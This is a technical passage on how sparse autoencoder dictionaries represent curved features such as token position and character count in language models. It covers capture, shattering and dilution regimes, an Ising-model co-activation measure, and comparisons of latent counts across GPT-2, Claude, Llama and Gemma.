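Changing one latent may not move an activation along the curve. On the ten-latent circle, adding the decoder vector at 36° to the point at 0° gives a vector at 18° with a length of 1.90, nearly twice the circle's radius. Reaching the point at 36° also requires removing the contribution of the latent at 0°. When Bhalla and colleagues instead moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

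### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues give names to the ways in which a dictionary can represent a curve. Let the curve lie in a space of $k$ dimensions. The dictionary captures the curve if a fixed set $S$ of at most $k$ latents reconstructs every point on it to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ on the curve}$$

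The same few latents then work together along the entire curve, and their activations change smoothly from point to point.

If the dictionary has more latents to spend on the curve, different latents can specialise in different regions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of this tiling:

- **Shattering:** one latent, or very few, is active in each region, and the sets of active latents in different regions hardly overlap.
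- **Dilution:** several latents are active in each region, the sets overlap heavily, and no group of at most $k$ latents accounts for the whole curve. The total number of latents is often about ten times $k$.

They also prove a condition for capture. The dictionary must reconstruct the curve accurately and contain $k$ latents that span the curve's space, and the cosine similarity between any two decoder vectors must stay below $1/(2k-1)$. That limit is 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for a curve in six dimensions. Neighbours on the ten-latent circle have a similarity of 0.81, so a tiled dictionary does not satisfy the condition. The proof also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing latents, which a trained encoder may not match.

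The limit of $k$ latents is strict because activations cannot be negative. Unless an offset helps, a dictionary needs at least three decoder vectors to reach every direction in a plane and at least seven in six dimensions. It could therefore use a compact, fixed group of latents and still slightly exceed the limit.

Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on data with a known answer, which they built from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. They trained dictionaries of 512 latents that allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once. The dictionaries captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active. With fewer, they split the shapes across unrelated latents, and with many more they became diluted. The regime thus depends on the permitted number of active latents as well as on the shape of the data.

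For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 19 and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions in which the concept lies. They conclude that the dictionaries are in the dilution regime.

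The nine concepts did not include token position or character count. They were colours, temperature, age, geography, days of the week, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. Sentence length is the closest of them, but it does not involve a line width. Layer 19 is also far from layer 5, where a probe predicts character count most accurately in this model. The curve is an average over concepts and dictionary types, so individual concepts may behave differently.

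### The co-activation test

Each regime should leave a different pattern in which latents are active together. To measure this, Bhalla and colleagues set $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not, and fit a model from statistical physics, the Ising model:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be, after allowing for all the other latents. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall, so a latent doesn't appear related to all the others just because it is active on nearly every token.

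For a group $G$ of latents, they define the signed cohesion as the average sign of the couplings over all pairs:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ab})$$

Capture should give a small group with a value near +1, because all its latents are active together. Shattering should give a large group with a value near −1. A large group with a value between the thresholds $-\tau$ and $+\tau$ counts as diluted, but the definition does not specify $\tau$.

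Nobody has published couplings for position or count latents, so applying these categories to those latents means inferring the couplings from the tuning curves. This assumes that couplings are positive between latents whose receptive fields overlap and negative between all others.

The ten count latents in Claude form 45 pairs. If only the nine pairs of neighbours overlap, the cohesion is (9 − 36)/45 = −0.6. At some counts three latents are active, so some second neighbours must overlap too. If all eight pairs of second neighbours overlapped, the cohesion would be −0.24. With $\tau = 0.5$, a cohesion of −0.6 would count as shattering and −0.24 as dilution. Neither label fits well, because both require far more latents than dimensions and Claude has ten latents for about six dimensions. The set is nearly as compact as in capture, but each latent is as localised as in shattering.

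The roughly 50 position latents in GPT-2 outnumber the three dimensions of the helix, which rules out capture. Their cohesion is −0.92 if only neighbours overlap and −0.84 if second neighbours overlap as well. On a long curve with many latents, the measure stays close to −1 because most pairs are far apart, even where each point has several active latents. The 50 latents would therefore probably count as shattered, but describing how they overlap would matter more than the label.

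### Why the numbers of latents differ

The published numbers come from different models and different searches:

| Model | Variable | Latents | Components and share of variance | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, input | Token position, 128 values | About 50 | 3 for 90%, over all 1,024 positions | High mean activation at some position |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, early layers | Character count, 150 values | 10 | 6 for 95% | Smooth tuning curve with high variance |
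| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | Character count, 150 values | 20, chosen in advance | 3 for 97% | Highest variance |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 11 | Character count, 150 values | 20, chosen in advance | 4 for 98% | Highest variance |
| Gemma 3 4B, all layers | Character count, peaks from 10 to 70 | 142 in 34 layers | 3 for 98% at layer 18 | Single bump of limited width |

The number of latents is not proportional to the number of dimensions. GPT-2 has about 17 position latents per dimension, while Claude has fewer than two character-count latents per dimension, even though Claude's dictionary is about 400 times as large.

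Part of the difference comes from the selection rules. T-Tech set the cut-off of 20 latents for Llama and Gemma 2, so that number doesn't show how many latents represent the count. The rule used for Claude requires high variance, which would favour broad latents over narrow ones like GPT-2's. The rule used for GPT-2 would admit latents with irregular tuning curves, which the search in Claude excluded. The total for Gemma 3 4B is summed over 34 separate dictionaries and averages about four latents per layer.

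Noise is another likely reason for the coarser tiling in Claude. At the input of GPT-2, every token at position 40 carries the same position vector, and the token embeddings add little in the directions that encode position, so narrow receptive fields can work. In Claude, the probes' typical error was about five characters, and the peaks of the ten latents are 15 characters apart on average. If the peaks were three characters apart, noise would often activate the wrong latents, and the finer tiling would help little.

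Variation in vector length could have a similar effect, because when Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on points at varying distances from the origin, the dictionaries did not tile. GPT-2's vector for a given position always has the same length, whereas in Claude the length of a token's projection into the count subspace varies. This variation would favour fewer latents in Claude, as observed, but it does not explain why those latents still have separate ranges.

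The length of the curve also affects the number of latents, since GPT-2's first position vectors are far apart and a longer stretch of curve takes more latents to cover. To separate these causes, one could add known amounts of noise to GPT-2's position vectors, train new dictionaries of the same size, and use the same selection rule throughout.

### Labels for the curve, groups for the latents

To draw the curve, researchers need the variable's value at every token. They also need the right variable, which the first probes in the Claude project did not target. The texts must let that variable vary independently of related quantities, which the T-Tech texts did not do because they all had the same line width.

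Training a dictionary does not require labels, but researchers then have to find out which latents belong together. Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude with tuning curves, which require the same character-count labels as the averages. Only the first clue, from the attribution graph, did not require labels.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for a way to group latents without labels. They took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and compared five measures of how closely the latents were related. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent is active given that another is separated the three concepts most clearly. Similarity between decoder vectors and correlation between activations failed to separate them. Nine latents are a small test, but it makes sense that decoder similarity would fail for latents that tile a curve, since latents for distant parts of the curve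 can point in nearly orthogonal or even opposite directions.

Applied to a whole dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, the coupling method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group no one had looked for, representing degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The paper still calls such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several variables make the pattern of co-activation less clear. The count latents in Claude that also depend on line width could cause this problem.

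If the method did find the ten count latents, researchers should be able to work out their order along the curve from the overlaps between neighbours. They would still need text with known character counts to learn the scale, for example that a latent is active from 35 to 55 characters.
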